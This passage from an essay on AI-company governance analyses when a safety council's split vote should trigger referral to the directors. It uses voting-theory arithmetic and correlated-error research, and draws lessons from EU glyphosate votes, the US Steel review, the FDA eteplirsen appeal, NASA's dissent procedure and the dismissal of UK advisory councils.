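Suppose the release would be a mistake. The probability that six particular members object and the other three approve is *p*⁶(1 − *p*)³. If the release would be fine, the same six are wrong and the same three are right, so the probability is *p*³(1 − *p*)⁶. Dividing the first by the second leaves (*p*/(1 − *p*))³, and the exponent is simply the margin of the vote. In general, with a margin of *m* against release,

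odds that the release is a mistake = odds before the vote × (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵐ

If *p* is 0.7, each vote of margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 7/3. Starting from even odds, a 6 to 3 vote, with its margin of three, raises them to 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%.

| Vote against release | Even odds, *p* = 0.7 | Even odds, *p* = 0.6 | One release in ten is a mistake, *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
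| 5 to 4 | 70% | 60% | 21% |
| 6 to 3 | 93% | 77% | 59% |
| 7 to 2 | 99% | 88% | 88% |

A 5 to 4 vote is worth no more than the opinion of one member, because the other eight votes cancel out. Only the margin matters, not the size of the council, so a 6 to 3 vote counts for exactly as much as a 3 to 0 vote. The same formula would give equal weight to a 51 to 48 vote in a body of 99, which seems absurd because members who were each right 70% of the time would hardly ever split so evenly. Such a result is a reason to doubt the 70% figure.

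The last column is probably the most realistic. Most releases that reach the council will presumably be acceptable, so when a bare majority opposes one, the chief executive is still more likely to be right than wrong. The directors can add her own judgement in the same way. If they start from even odds but think she is right 90% of the time, her support counts 9 to 1 in favour of the release, and a 6 to 3 vote against it again brings them to 59%.

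### How readily members object

So far we have assumed that each member is as likely to miss a bad release as to object to a good one. Real councils may be more prone to one of these errors than the other, which changes what the authority can infer from a vote.

Members who dislike confronting the chief executive might object to half of all bad releases and only a tenth of good ones. If a release is equally likely to be good or bad before the vote, three objections from nine such members make it 79% likely to be a mistake, even though the council has voted 6 to 3 in favour. Nervous members might object to nine in ten bad releases but also to half of the good ones. On average, nine of them would raise about eight objections to a bad release and four or five to a good one. Six objections is closer to the number expected for a good release, so with the same starting odds, a 6 to 3 vote against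 release leaves only a 21% chance that it is a mistake.

The directors therefore need to know how often this council objects. A vote against release means something different from a council that has opposed six of forty decisions than from one that has opposed thirty. The directors will have no such record for the first year or two, so they will have to guess.

### When members make the same mistake

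Independence is the least plausible of Condorcet's assumptions. Council members may have trained in the same field, and they all read test results that the company compiled. If several of them ask the same AI assistant to summarise the file, they may all miss whatever it left out.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a way to calculate the damage. In their model each voter's judgement mixes a component that everyone shares with one that is the voter's own. The correlation *ρ* measures the size of the shared component. It is 0 if voters err independently and close to 1 if they nearly always err together. Even in an infinitely large committee, a majority would still err with probability

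Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* at 0.7 and *ρ* at 0.5, that comes to 23%. One member alone is wrong 30% of the time, so an infinitely large council would remove less than a quarter of the error.

For the nine-member council, with *p* at 0.7 and even odds before the vote, the same model gives the following probabilities that the release is a mistake.

| Vote against release | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.2 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
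|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 3 | 93% | 77% | 64% |
| 9 to 0 | 99.9% or more | 98% | 91% |

When the correlation between members' errors is 0.5, a 6 to 3 vote gives the directors weaker evidence than one member's opinion would on its own. Members whose errors are so strongly correlated should mostly agree, so a split suggests that their shared evidence was ambiguous.

Li and Hai measured these correlations in AI systems. They collected 174,384 votes by asking 28 language models to approve or reject answers in four tasks: checking facts against evidence, checking solutions to mathematical problems, reviewing code, and telling true statements from common misconceptions. Among the openly available models for which it could be estimated, the average correlation between models from different families was about 0.6. Repeated runs of one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three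 such runs did almost no better than a single run. Council members who all consult the same assistant may have a similar problem.

The second half of their work concerns how many approvals a committee should require. They score a voting rule by its expected loss:

*R* = P(reject | good) + *κ* × P(accept | bad)

Here *κ* is the odds that a proposal is bad, multiplied by how many times worse it is to accept a bad proposal than to reject a good one. If one release in ten is bad and a bad release does a hundred times as much harm as a needless refusal, *κ* is about 11. With nine independent members who are each right 70% of the time, the best rule requires at least six approvals, because a 6 to 3 vote in favour multiplies the odds that the release is good by 12.7, which exceeds *κ*, while a bare majority of 5 to 4 multiplies them by only 2.3.

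Li and Hai set the thresholds on half of the test items and tried them on the other half. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Thresholds that accounted for how serious each kind of mistake was, but assumed that errors were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Also allowing for shared errors reduced it to 50.77. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore came from considering which mistake was worse, which a company can do without measuring any correlations.

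The algebra also applies to people, but the measurements do not carry over. The models voted alone on questions with known answers, and their jobs were not at risk. Nobody knows how correlated the votes of an AI company's council members are, and release decisions rarely have a known correct answer. Some of the six may also agree with the chief executive about every fact but accept less risk than she does. Jury theorems cannot settle who should prevail in that case, because neither side is making an error.

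### Members who vote against their own opinion

The calculations also assume that members vote according to their own judgment. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed why jurors might not do so when a conviction must be unanimous. A juror's vote changes the verdict only when everyone else has voted to convict. If the others are voting honestly, their agreement is strong evidence of guilt, so she has reason to vote to convict even if she thinks the evidence points to innocence. In their model, unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

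The same problem would arise if a referral needed all nine members to object. A member who thinks the release is safe can affect the outcome only when the other eight have objected. Starting from even odds, eight honest objections would make it 879 to 1 that the release is a mistake, and her own contrary opinion would reduce that only to 377 to 1, so she objects too. But if every member reasons this way, nine objections no longer show that nine members think the release is a mistake. Under a rule that needs five objections, her vote matters only when the others have split 4 to 4, so it makes sense for her to vote for what she believes.

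People do behave somewhat like this. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six played a game modelled on jury service. Under a unanimity rule, a large fraction of players voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information favoured acquittal. The theory matched individual votes better than it matched the groups' decisions.

Discussion before the vote may remove much of the problem. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, Coughlan's reply to the theory, allows for communication and mistrials. In his model, jurors hold a straw vote before the binding one, and it can be in each juror's interest to reveal what she knows. The council in the example already votes twice, before and after the chief executive's written answer, so its first vote could partly serve as a straw vote. This works best if members want the same thing, because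 a member who wants the release stopped regardless of the evidence has no reason to be frank in a straw vote.

### Experts who hide their disagreements

Experts may also hide their views to protect their reputations. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models a committee whose members want to make a good decision and to look competent. In the model, competent people all see the truth, so an outsider who notices a disagreement infers that somebody on the committee is not competent. Members on both sides therefore prefer to show a united front once the committee has decided.

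This can distort the decision as well as how members present it. In an earlier version, Visser and Swank (2005) consider a project that should go ahead only if every member privately thinks it is good. Approving the project therefore implies that they all agreed, while stopping it suggests that they may have disagreed. Members who care enough about their reputations will approve a project they should stop. For an AI council, this temptation would be strongest if all nine members had to approve a release.

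Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, looked for such behaviour in the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Until 1993 most members did not know that anyone kept the tapes of their meetings. The committee then agreed to publish transcripts with a five-year delay. The economist Ellen Meade had coded both what voting members said about the chairman's proposal and how they voted on it.

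| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 |
| Disagreed in discussion | 48 | 27 |
| Voted against | 35 | 13 |
| Disagreed in discussion but voted in favour | 27 | 16 |

In 43 of the 75 cases where a member spoke against the proposal, that member then voted for it. An authority that saw only the votes would have missed more than half of the spoken objections. After the committee agreed to publish, members disagreed less often in the meeting. Laurence Meyer, who joined the board in 1996, recalled that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, visited board members beforehand and later tested his views at a Monday board meeting, where the discussion was freer.

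Swank and colleagues admit that Greenspan's dominance makes the committee unusual. They also consider whether interest rates had simply become less contentious, but argue that conditions were, if anything, more volatile after 1993. The numbers are small and there is no comparison group, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Still, it suggests that if the company publishes each member's vote, the council may settle its differences in private before voting, and a result reported to the directors as 9 to 0 may have begun as 5 to 4. A secretariat could collect members' written positions privately before they talk. These would be more useful to the directors than the final tally, provided the members trusted the company to keep them private.

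### When referral pays

Even good evidence that the chief executive is wrong does not settle whether to refer the dispute, because the directors make mistakes too and a hearing takes time. Li and Hai's way of adding up losses extends naturally to this second stage. Let *q* be the probability, after the vote, that her decision is wrong. The directors reverse a wrong decision with probability *r* and a right one with probability *s*. Correcting a wrong decision saves *H*, reversing a right one costs *B*, and the referral itself costs *D*, mostly in delay. Referral pays if

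*q* × *r* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *s* × *B* + *D*

or, solving for *q*, if

*q* > (*sB* + *D*)/(*rH* + *sB*)

Suppose a bad release would cost $100 million, blocking a good one would cost $20 million, and a referral costs $5 million. The directors reverse 70% of wrong decisions and 20% of right ones. Referring an approval is then worthwhile if the chance that it is wrong exceeds (4 + 5)/(70 + 4), or about 12%.

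If one release in ten is a mistake, a 6 to 3 vote by independent members raises *q* to 59%, and a referral is worth about $34 million on average. With a correlation of 0.5 between the members, the same vote raises *q* only to 16%, and the referral is worth about $3 million. If the delay cost $30 million instead of $5 million, the threshold would rise to 46%, so referral would still pay with the independent council but would lose money with the correlated one.

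These figures are invented, but they show that the case for referral depends on how well the directors can tell good decisions from bad and how much harm a mistake would do. If the directors reverse 45% of both good and bad decisions, referral is still worthwhile after the independent vote, because a decision opposed by that majority is probably wrong, but it loses about $5 million after the correlated vote. If the company plans to publish the model's weights and a mistake would cost $1 billion, the threshold falls to about 1%, and almost any majority against the plan would justify a hearing.

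### Courts where a dissent opens an appeal

In some American courts, disagreement among the judges has automatically triggered review by a higher court. The parallel with a council is imperfect because the dissenting judges have lost the vote, but the court is still split in the sense used here.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, chooses most of its cases. But a party that loses in the court below, the Appellate Division, can appeal as of right if at least two justices dissented in its favour on a question of law. Until 1985, one dissent was enough (Newman and Ahmuty, *Dissent-Based Appeals as of Right to the Court Of Appeals*, 2025). In 2024, only five of the 75 civil appeals the court decided came by this route. It affirmed three and reversed two.

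*Appellate Division on Appeal* (Cherna, Blain-Lewis and Bonventre, 2007) examined all 254 divided Appellate Division decisions from 2000 to 2005 that the Court of Appeals had reviewed by June 2006. These included cases with a single dissent and cases that arrived by permission. The Court of Appeals affirmed 69%. In the other 31%, broadly speaking, the dissenters' side won.

The match between that 69% and the 70% that the margin formula gives for a 3 to 2 vote is a coincidence. The Appellate Division issued 878 divided decisions in those years and fewer than a third reached the higher court, so the 254 are hardly a random sample. There is also no figure for unanimous decisions to compare with the 69%. Cherna and colleagues warn that winning on appeal does not make a judge right.

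The figures for individual justices may be more useful to a company. The Court of Appeals sided with Justice John Lawton in six of his eight dissents and with Justice Leo Hayes in one of his thirteen. A board of directors could keep a similar record for council members and give more weight to those who had done well. However, several of the justices the higher court agreed with most often had voted strongly for defendants in civil cases, so their success may reflect a shared outlook more than good legal judgment. Likewise, a council member the directors often sided with might just share their appetite for risk.

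Referral takes time. According to the New York Court of Appeals' *Annual Report of the Clerk of the Court* (2026), a fully argued appeal took an average of 13.4 months from filing to decision in 2025. Twelve of those months passed before oral argument, and the judges then took 38 days to decide. A company could cut most of the equivalent wait by having both sides' papers ready when the council votes.

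North Carolina had a lower threshold, with one dissent on a three-judge panel giving the losing party a right of appeal to the state's Supreme Court. The legislature abolished this rule for cases filed from 3 October 2023. The change offers a rough test of whether people object more often when an objection forces a hearing. If judges had been dissenting to send cases to the Supreme Court, dissents should have become rarer after the rule ended.

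By July 2025, the share of North Carolina Court of Appeals opinions with a dissent was, if anything, rising slightly, according to *Are North Carolina Court of Appeals Judges Dissenting Less* (Leerberg, 2025). Leerberg suggests that judges may simply dissent when they disagree, though he allows that old habits may take longer to fade. Some cases under the old rule were also still coming through, including 11 of the 30 opinions that the court released on 16 July. With those reservations, the result is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that a referral rule would make a council object just to get a hearing. Council members may also be slower to object than judges if the chief executive has a say in whether they keep their seats.

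## What higher authorities do with the disputes they receive

The formula for when referral is worthwhile depends on how often a company's directors reverse wrong decisions and how often they reverse right ones. Nobody has measured either rate. The best available substitute is evidence from disputes that went to a higher authority. The four discussed here came from European committees, an American panel on foreign investment, a senior drug reviewer and the engineers at NASA, the American space agency.

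### Europe's appeal committee

The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes many detailed decisions under EU laws, such as which weedkillers may stay on the market. Committees of officials from the member countries check its drafts using one of two procedures set out in *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011*.

In the *advisory procedure*, the committee gives an opinion, by simple majority if it votes. The Commission must take "the utmost account" of the opinion but need not follow it. The *examination procedure* covers more important subjects, including health, safety, the environment and tax, and gives the committee real power. An opinion for or against a draft needs a *qualified majority*, which Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years* (2023) gives as at least 55% of the countries, or 15 of the 27, with at least 65% of the EU's population. If neither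 side reaches that threshold, the result is *no opinion*.

A draft on health or safety that fails at this stage can go to an *appeal committee*, which votes by the same majority.

| Result of the vote | After the first committee | After the appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favour | The Commission must adopt the draft | The Commission must adopt the draft |
| Qualified majority against | The Commission may not adopt it, but can amend it or appeal | The Commission may not adopt it |
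| No opinion | The Commission may not adopt it, but can amend it or appeal | The Commission may adopt it |

The appeal committee normally meets between two and six weeks after the referral and has two months to give its opinion. It is a higher authority only in a limited sense, because the same countries sit on it, usually with more senior representatives, and a Commission official chairs it. American export licensing has a similar weakness.

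On a health question, the Commission cannot act if the first committee deadlocks, but it may act if the appeal committee deadlocks. In the regulation's preamble, it promises to use that discretion to avoid, as far as possible, going against a "predominant position" in the appeal committee on sensitive subjects such as food safety, but countries that abstain don't form a predominant position.

Under the regulation's separate rule for emergencies, the Commission can adopt a measure and send it to the appeal committee immediately afterwards if delay would seriously disrupt farm markets or put the EU's money at risk. It must repeal the measure if the committee votes against it. A similar rule would suit an urgent pause in training an AI model, which a chief executive could order at once and defend later.

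### Maize and weedkiller

The procedure is least useful for decisions on genetically modified food and feed. The European Commission has acknowledged that member countries had never reached a qualified majority for or against authorising one of these products, and that the appeal committee had always repeated the deadlock. The European Commission's *Overall Voting Result on a Formal Opinion* (2013) records the result of one vote as "no opinion".

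Even a large majority of governments may not be able to reject a proposal. In February 2014, under an older version of the rules, 19 of the 28 governments opposed letting farmers grow a genetically modified maize called 1507, while five supported it and four abstained. The 19 fell short of the weighted majority they needed to reject it.

Such deadlocks are a small part of the Commission's work, but they are the disputes people most want a higher authority to settle. The Commission adopted 1,494 implementing acts, the kind of decision these committees check, in 2016 alone. By its own count, it had to adopt 17 acts on sensitive products without the countries' support in 2015 and 2016.

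In one case, the renewal of the widely used weedkiller glyphosate, the appeal did change the result. On 9 November 2017 the first committee could not agree on a five-year renewal. When the appeal committee voted later that month, 18 countries with 65.71% of the EU's population were in favour and nine were against, according to the European Commission (2017). Two changes contributed to this result, and neither had much to do with new science. Three countries that had abstained because they wanted a longer renewal accepted five years as a compromise. Germany had also abstained the first time, but its agriculture minister voted in favour at the appeal without the environment minister's agreement, and the proposal would have failed without his vote.

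By 2022, EU countries were deadlocked again. Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year* reported that they had twice failed to agree on extending glyphosate's approval for one year, and the Commission extended it anyway.

The full renewal in 2023 was based on a long scientific review. National experts submitted a draft assessment in June 2021, a public consultation followed that autumn, and the European Food Safety Authority delivered its conclusions in July 2023 (European Commission, 2023). The first committee voted on a ten-year renewal on 13 October without reaching a majority either way. With the existing approval due to expire on 15 December, the European Commission (2023) said it would take the proposal to the appeal committee.

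That committee voted on the same text on 16 November. Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023) names eight of the countries that voted in favour and three that voted against (Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg). Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium abstained. Those five have more than half of the EU's population, so neither side could have reached 65%. The appeal took 34 days and left the Commission free to decide alone, and it renewed the approval.

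The Commission said it had no other choice. It did have to decide before the approval expired, but under the regulation it *may* adopt a draft after a second deadlock, so it could have offered a shorter renewal or different conditions. The governments also kept some power, since each country can still restrict glyphosate on its own territory, as the Commission noted in a statement reproduced by the University of Reading.

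In the glyphosate votes, the countries passed a hard choice back to the Commission. A government that abstains can tell its farmers that it did not oppose the product and its environmentalists that the Commission approved it. Critics of referral worry about the opposite problem, that decision-makers will pass hard choices upwards.

### A reform that would have exposed the abstainers

In February 2017 the European Commission proposed to change this, saying its sole aim was to improve the appeal stage so that countries would share political responsibility for sensitive decisions. The text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2017)85* (2017) would have let the chair call a further meeting of the appeal committee, at ministerial level, after a deadlock. The proposal would also have left abstentions out of the count, made each country's vote public, and let the Commission ask the Council of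 Ministers for a non-binding opinion.

If abstentions had not counted in 2023, the renewal would almost certainly have passed, because only three countries voted against it. So the reform would probably not have changed the decision on glyphosate, but the countries in favour would have had to take responsibility for it.

Parltrack, a website that follows European legislation, records that the proposal stalled in negotiations between the EU's institutions. It had not become law by the 2023 vote. The reform needed governments' approval, and those that found abstaining convenient had little reason to agree. The examination procedure also applies to some decisions under the EU's AI Act, so its deadlocks may recur there.

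### One steel merger and two presidents

In December 2023 Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, agreed to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion including debt. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs, had to judge whether the sale threatened national security. Its members come from nine government departments and offices, and it tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, it refers the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide. If he does nothing, the companies can go ahead.

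Some members feared that Nippon would let American steel production decline. According to press reports, the US trade representative opposed the sale, while officials at the Treasury and at the State and Defense departments saw no serious security risk. On 23 December 2024 the committee told President Biden that it had no consensus, and he blocked the deal 11 days later, on 3 January.

The committee's work is unlikely to have persuaded Biden. He had said in March 2024, an election year, that US Steel should stay in American hands. The union representing its workers opposed the sale, as did Donald Trump, then his opponent. The companies sued, claiming that Biden had made up his mind for political reasons before the review finished.

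Trump took office later that month, and in April he ordered the committee to review the purchase again. On 13 June, 67 days after that order, he allowed the purchase with conditions. Nippon promised about $11 billion of investment by 2028. The government received a "golden share", which lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or closing plants.

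Two presidents decided the same dispute within six months of each other and reached opposite answers. The reversal was less arbitrary than it looks, because the second president was considering a better offer. He also had a second review by the committee, which gave him more new material than Biden considered in his 11 days. Biden could perhaps have obtained similar terms by asking for them.

Sending such a question to a politician is defensible because nobody can measure how much it matters that Americans own a steelmaker, and voters can remove a president whose priorities they dislike. It is less defensible if the president announced his decision before the advisers finished, because the committee's disagreement then serves mainly to put the matter in front of him, and it matters little which members had the better evidence.

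A company's directors can be political in this sense without belonging to a party. If they have told investors that a model will be on sale by the summer, they are in much the same position as Biden was, and six objecting council members would be right to question whether the hearing could change the decision.

### The drug reviewer who appealed

Eteplirsen, one of the drugs that the FDA approved after a negative committee vote, was also the subject of a bitter dispute inside the agency in 2016. The drug treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which boys gradually lose the use of their muscles because their bodies make almost none of a protein called dystrophin. Its manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, sought *accelerated approval*. A company can get this before proving that patients get better if it shows that the drug affects some other measure, such as the level of a protein,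 that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. It must then confirm the benefit in further trials.

Both sides accepted that eteplirsen raised dystrophin levels, but they disagreed about whether the rise was large enough to matter. The most reliable results came from 12 patients, whose dystrophin increased by an average of about 0.3% of the normal level. Only one patient gained more than 1%.

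Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, thought this sufficient. She argued that nobody had established a minimum effective amount of dystrophin, and that refusing a drug that works is also a serious mistake that harms patients. She also said that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" to keep developing such drugs. Ellis Unger, who ran the office that would normally have made the decision, wanted to refuse approval, as did the review team. He thought that dystrophin would have to reach about 10% of normal to affect the disease, and he feared that approval would signal that political pressure guided the agency.

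Woodcock completed her decision in favour of approval on 14 July 2016, and Unger appealed four days later, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys 51 Clinical Development Timeline* (2016). The appeal went first to a standing board under Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist. Borio told the commissioner in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (2016) that the board's job was to check procedure, by asking whether Unger had been able to put his case and whether the centre had considered all the relevant evidence. The board answered yes to both questions and recommended against sending the decision back.

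The board was plainly uncomfortable with the result. Woodcock had told the reviewers in May that she intended to approve the drug, before she had seen even their draft reviews, and the board feared that this had chilled the scientific debate. It also noticed a gap in the rules, which were written for disputes whose substance somebody in the centre had already reviewed. Only Woodcock had done so here, and she was one of the two parties. An expert panel within the centre could have reviewed the dispute, but Unger and Woodcock had agreed to skip that step. It might have taken another 50 working days, and neither expected it to change Woodcock's mind.

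The board therefore urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science thoroughly himself or appoint a panel of experts to do it. Speaking for herself, Borio added that the data did not justify approval.

### Why the commissioner deferred

Califf left the decision with Woodcock. In his ruling of 16 September, he said that he had no more technical expertise than the people already involved and that the record adequately supported her conclusion, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. He later also explained that he did not think "a political appointee should be delving into individual product decisions", according to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016).

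Deferring to career staff is a respectable principle, because a commissioner who blocks a drug against their advice may have a successor who forces one through against it. But the principle gave Califf little help, because the career staff disagreed with one another. Unger had the whole review team and the head of the Office of New Drugs on his side. Deferring to career staff therefore meant deferring to the most senior of them, whose decision was under appeal.

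In the same ruling, Califf criticized some of the evidence and called for the correction or retraction of a 2013 paper, funded by Sarepta, that had raised families' hopes for the drug. The paper's corresponding author told Retraction Watch that the criticisms were unfounded (*Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction*).

When Califf circulated a draft of his ruling, Unger replied that two analyses of the same stored muscle samples had differed tenfold. Woodcock had not known this when she approved the drug, but Unger had admitted to Borio's board that his charts on this point would probably not have changed her decision. Borio complained that the draft never mentioned the 0.3% figure. The final ruling did address whether the amount was sufficient, so circulating the draft seems to have improved the explanation, though not the decision.

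The appeal took 60 days and passed through two levels, and no one at either level independently decided whether Unger was right. The FDA announced the approval on 19 September.

Later evidence has not so far vindicated Woodcock. The FDA required a trial to confirm that eteplirsen helps patients, as RAPS reported at the time, but Sarepta did not carry it out promptly. The argument resumed over golodirsen, a similar drug from the same company. Unger objected to relying on the same measure, and the FDA at first refused approval. This time the company appealed, and Peter Stein, then head of the Office of New Drugs, ruled that the drug should be on the market, though he drew attention to the late eteplirsen trial (Citeline's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* describes the dispute). Unger's earlier appeal had led to a ruling on procedure instead.

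In November 2025 Sarepta announced that the confirmatory trial of golodirsen and a third drug, casimersen, had missed its main goal. By then, no trial had confirmed that eteplirsen works. This favours Unger's view but doesn't settle the matter, because the failed trial tested other drugs and a trial can miss a small but real effect.

### NASA's rule for dissent

In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. NASA engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, and managers refused. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The official investigation found that managers had in effect required the engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the managers should have been looking for proof that it was safe.

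NASA then gave its engineering, safety and medical experts their own lines of authority, separate from the managers whose programmes they check. It also set up a procedure that it now calls *formal dissent*. A team member who disagrees with a decision can accept it, record her disagreement but support the decision, or dissent formally. If she dissents formally, the dispute goes through these steps.

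1. The two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions, their reasons and what each recommends.

2. They present it to the next level of management and to the independent experts at that level.

3. If that does not resolve the matter, the dissenter can take it further up, as far as NASA's Administrator.

There is no automatic standstill. A manager can sometimes continue at her own risk during the appeal, provided that she tells the level above.

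In 2006, NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, ruled on the risk itself in a dispute over launching the shuttle Discovery, which Califf declined to do in his case. NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer had both voted against the launch because foam could still come loose from the shuttle's fuel tank. They did not press their objections further, since the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. Griffin heard them out, decided to launch and accepted responsibility for the decision. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight is weak evidence that he was right.

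### Bringing two astronauts home

Boeing's Starliner capsule took the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station in June 2024 for a test flight meant to last between eight and 14 days (Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*). On the way, several of its thrusters failed and helium leaked from the system that feeds them. Boeing argued that Starliner could still bring the astronauts home safely, but many NASA engineers were not convinced. The alternative was to send the capsule back empty and keep the astronauts on the station until a SpaceX capsule could collect them the following year.

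NASA faced a deadline because the next crew was waiting to launch on another SpaceX capsule, which needed Starliner's docking port. NASA also had to know whether to leave two of that capsule's seats empty for Wilmore and Williams. By early August, managers were saying publicly that their engineers disagreed and that they needed an answer before the end of the month.

NASA postponed the SpaceX launch from August to late September and used the time to get more evidence. Engineers had fired a similar thruster repeatedly on the ground and found that a Teflon seal could swell in the heat and restrict the flow of propellant. This could explain the failures, but the engineers still could not predict with confidence how the thrusters would behave during the descent.

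On 24 August the dispute went to an agency-wide review. The NASA organisations represented there all favoured sending Starliner back empty, and the Administrator, Bill Nelson, announced that decision the same day. Boeing had still considered it safe for the crew to return in Starliner. The capsule landed in early September, and the astronauts came home in March 2025.

Because NASA's side was unanimous by the end, nobody had to take a formal dissent past that review. The procedure may have had an effect earlier, since managers who wanted a quick return knew that any engineer they outvoted could appeal to Nelson. The safe landing doesn't show that the engineers worried too much, because even if the chance of a fatal failure had been one in 50, the capsule would still have landed safely 49 times out of 50.

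### What NASA published later

NASA commissioned an independent investigation in February 2025. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* describes its remit, which covered the organisation and its culture as well as the technical faults. NASA released the report on 19 February 2026. The investigators blamed faulty hardware, inadequate testing, poor leadership and cultural problems that had "collectively posed unacceptable risks to crew safety", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA report reveals the failures that left two astronauts stranded*.

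This supports the decision to bring the capsule back empty, but reflects much less well on how NASA reached it. Republic World's *Technical Difficulties Apparent* (2026) reports that the investigators described breakdowns in communication and unprofessional conduct during the mission. The decision turned out well, but people at NASA treated each other badly even though they had a formal route for disagreement.

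NASA did not initially refer the classification of Boeing's Starliner flight to a higher authority, or class the flight as a serious mishap. *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (ClickOrlando, 2026) reported that Jared Isaacman, who had since become Administrator, called the initial classification a mistake and attributed it to internal pressure to keep Boeing in the programme and flights on schedule. He raised it to a Type A mishap, the most serious category, which also includes the Columbia accident. A referral rule covers only the decisions listed in it, so a company that refers disputed releases but not disputed incident reports could make the same mistake.

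Isaacman was criticising other people's decisions, which is easier than criticising one's own, but he did publish the report. NASASpaceflight (2026) quotes his letter telling staff that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a standing council of outside experts, would brief Congress. Boeing replied that it had already made substantial progress on the technical problems and its culture.

### Did referral improve the decisions?

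| Dispute | Who disagreed | Who received it | Time taken | Decision | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glyphosate, 2023 | EU countries with each other | The same countries, in an appeal committee | 34 days | None, so the Commission renewed the approval | None |
| US Steel | Government departments with each other | President Biden, then President Trump | 11 days, then 67 | Blocked, then allowed on conditions | Little for Biden; a second review and better terms for Trump |
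| Eteplirsen | A senior reviewer with his centre's director | A review board, then the commissioner | 60 days | Approval upheld | A discrepancy in the data, but no independent review of the science |
| Starliner | NASA engineers with Boeing | An agency review and the Administrator | About three weeks | Empty return | Thruster tests |

All the recipients answered in under ten weeks, and the arguments before each referral had usually lasted much longer. This is faster than the complaints about export licences would suggest. In three cases an external deadline helped: the expiry of an approval, the president's 15-day limit and the next launch.

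Disputes that were decided quickly did not always get a proper hearing. The appeal committee voted again on the same text, Biden had already announced his view, and Califf declined to judge the science. In each case, the losing side got a second decision from someone who had not re-examined its argument. NASA was the only case in which the recipient had its own experts, new test results and a reason to rule on the substance.

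NASA's choice was also easier because it could keep the astronauts on the station for months, at considerable cost but in reasonable safety. Califf had no equally safe way to wait, because boys with Duchenne lose muscle every month. A company's directors will find it easier to side with six worried council members if they can delay the release for a test than if a rival is about to launch.

Four disputes are too few to estimate the two reversal rates in the referral formula. These four are well known because they were contentious, whereas disputes that a superior settles quickly and quietly don't make the news. All four took place in government. In most of them, nobody knows even now what the right answer was, or what the original decision-maker would have done if referral had been impossible. A company could estimate the rates better by recording every referral, including routine ones, and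 asking someone outside the dispute to judge two years later whether the directors had been right.

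## What happens to councils that disagree

Every rule described so far depends on the council still existing when the next dispute arises. A chief executive who dislikes a 6 to 3 vote could replace the six members, close the council or stop showing it her plans. If she can do so freely, it hardly matters whether the council has a power of referral or a veto.

### A lecture on drugs

British ministers must by law consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before they change a drug's legal class. In 2008 most of its members wanted to keep cannabis in class C, the least serious of three. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved it up to class B. In February 2009 the council advised moving ecstasy down from class A, and she rejected that advice too.

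David Nutt, the psychiatrist who by then chaired the council, continued to criticise these decisions in public. In October 2009 a research centre at King's College London published a lecture in which he argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. Alan Johnson, who had replaced Smith, dismissed Nutt on 30 October, saying he could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Nutt maintained that he had been speaking as a scientist.

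Johnson had a point, because a minister may find it hard to work with an adviser who campaigns against his decisions. But the council's advice was already public, Smith had made her decisions months earlier, and Nutt was describing evidence in his own field.

Five other members resigned within two weeks, and two more the following spring. One of those two was the council's vet, a post the law then required, so her departure briefly threatened to delay a ban on another drug, mephedrone. Parliament dropped the requirement in 2011. Cannabis stayed in class B and ecstasy in class A.

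The government published principles for dealing with scientific advisers in March 2010, and the Home Office agreed a working protocol with the drugs council in 2011. Under the principles, advisers may speak publicly about their work even when it conflicts with policy. A minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first, and should explain the decision publicly. But under the principles both sides should avoid undermining mutual trust, and a minister could easily accuse an outspoken adviser of doing that. Neither document took away the home secretary's power to dismiss advisers.

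### Seventeen vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, on who should get which vaccines. The CDC can reject its advice, but most private health plans must cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to the patient. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 committee members.

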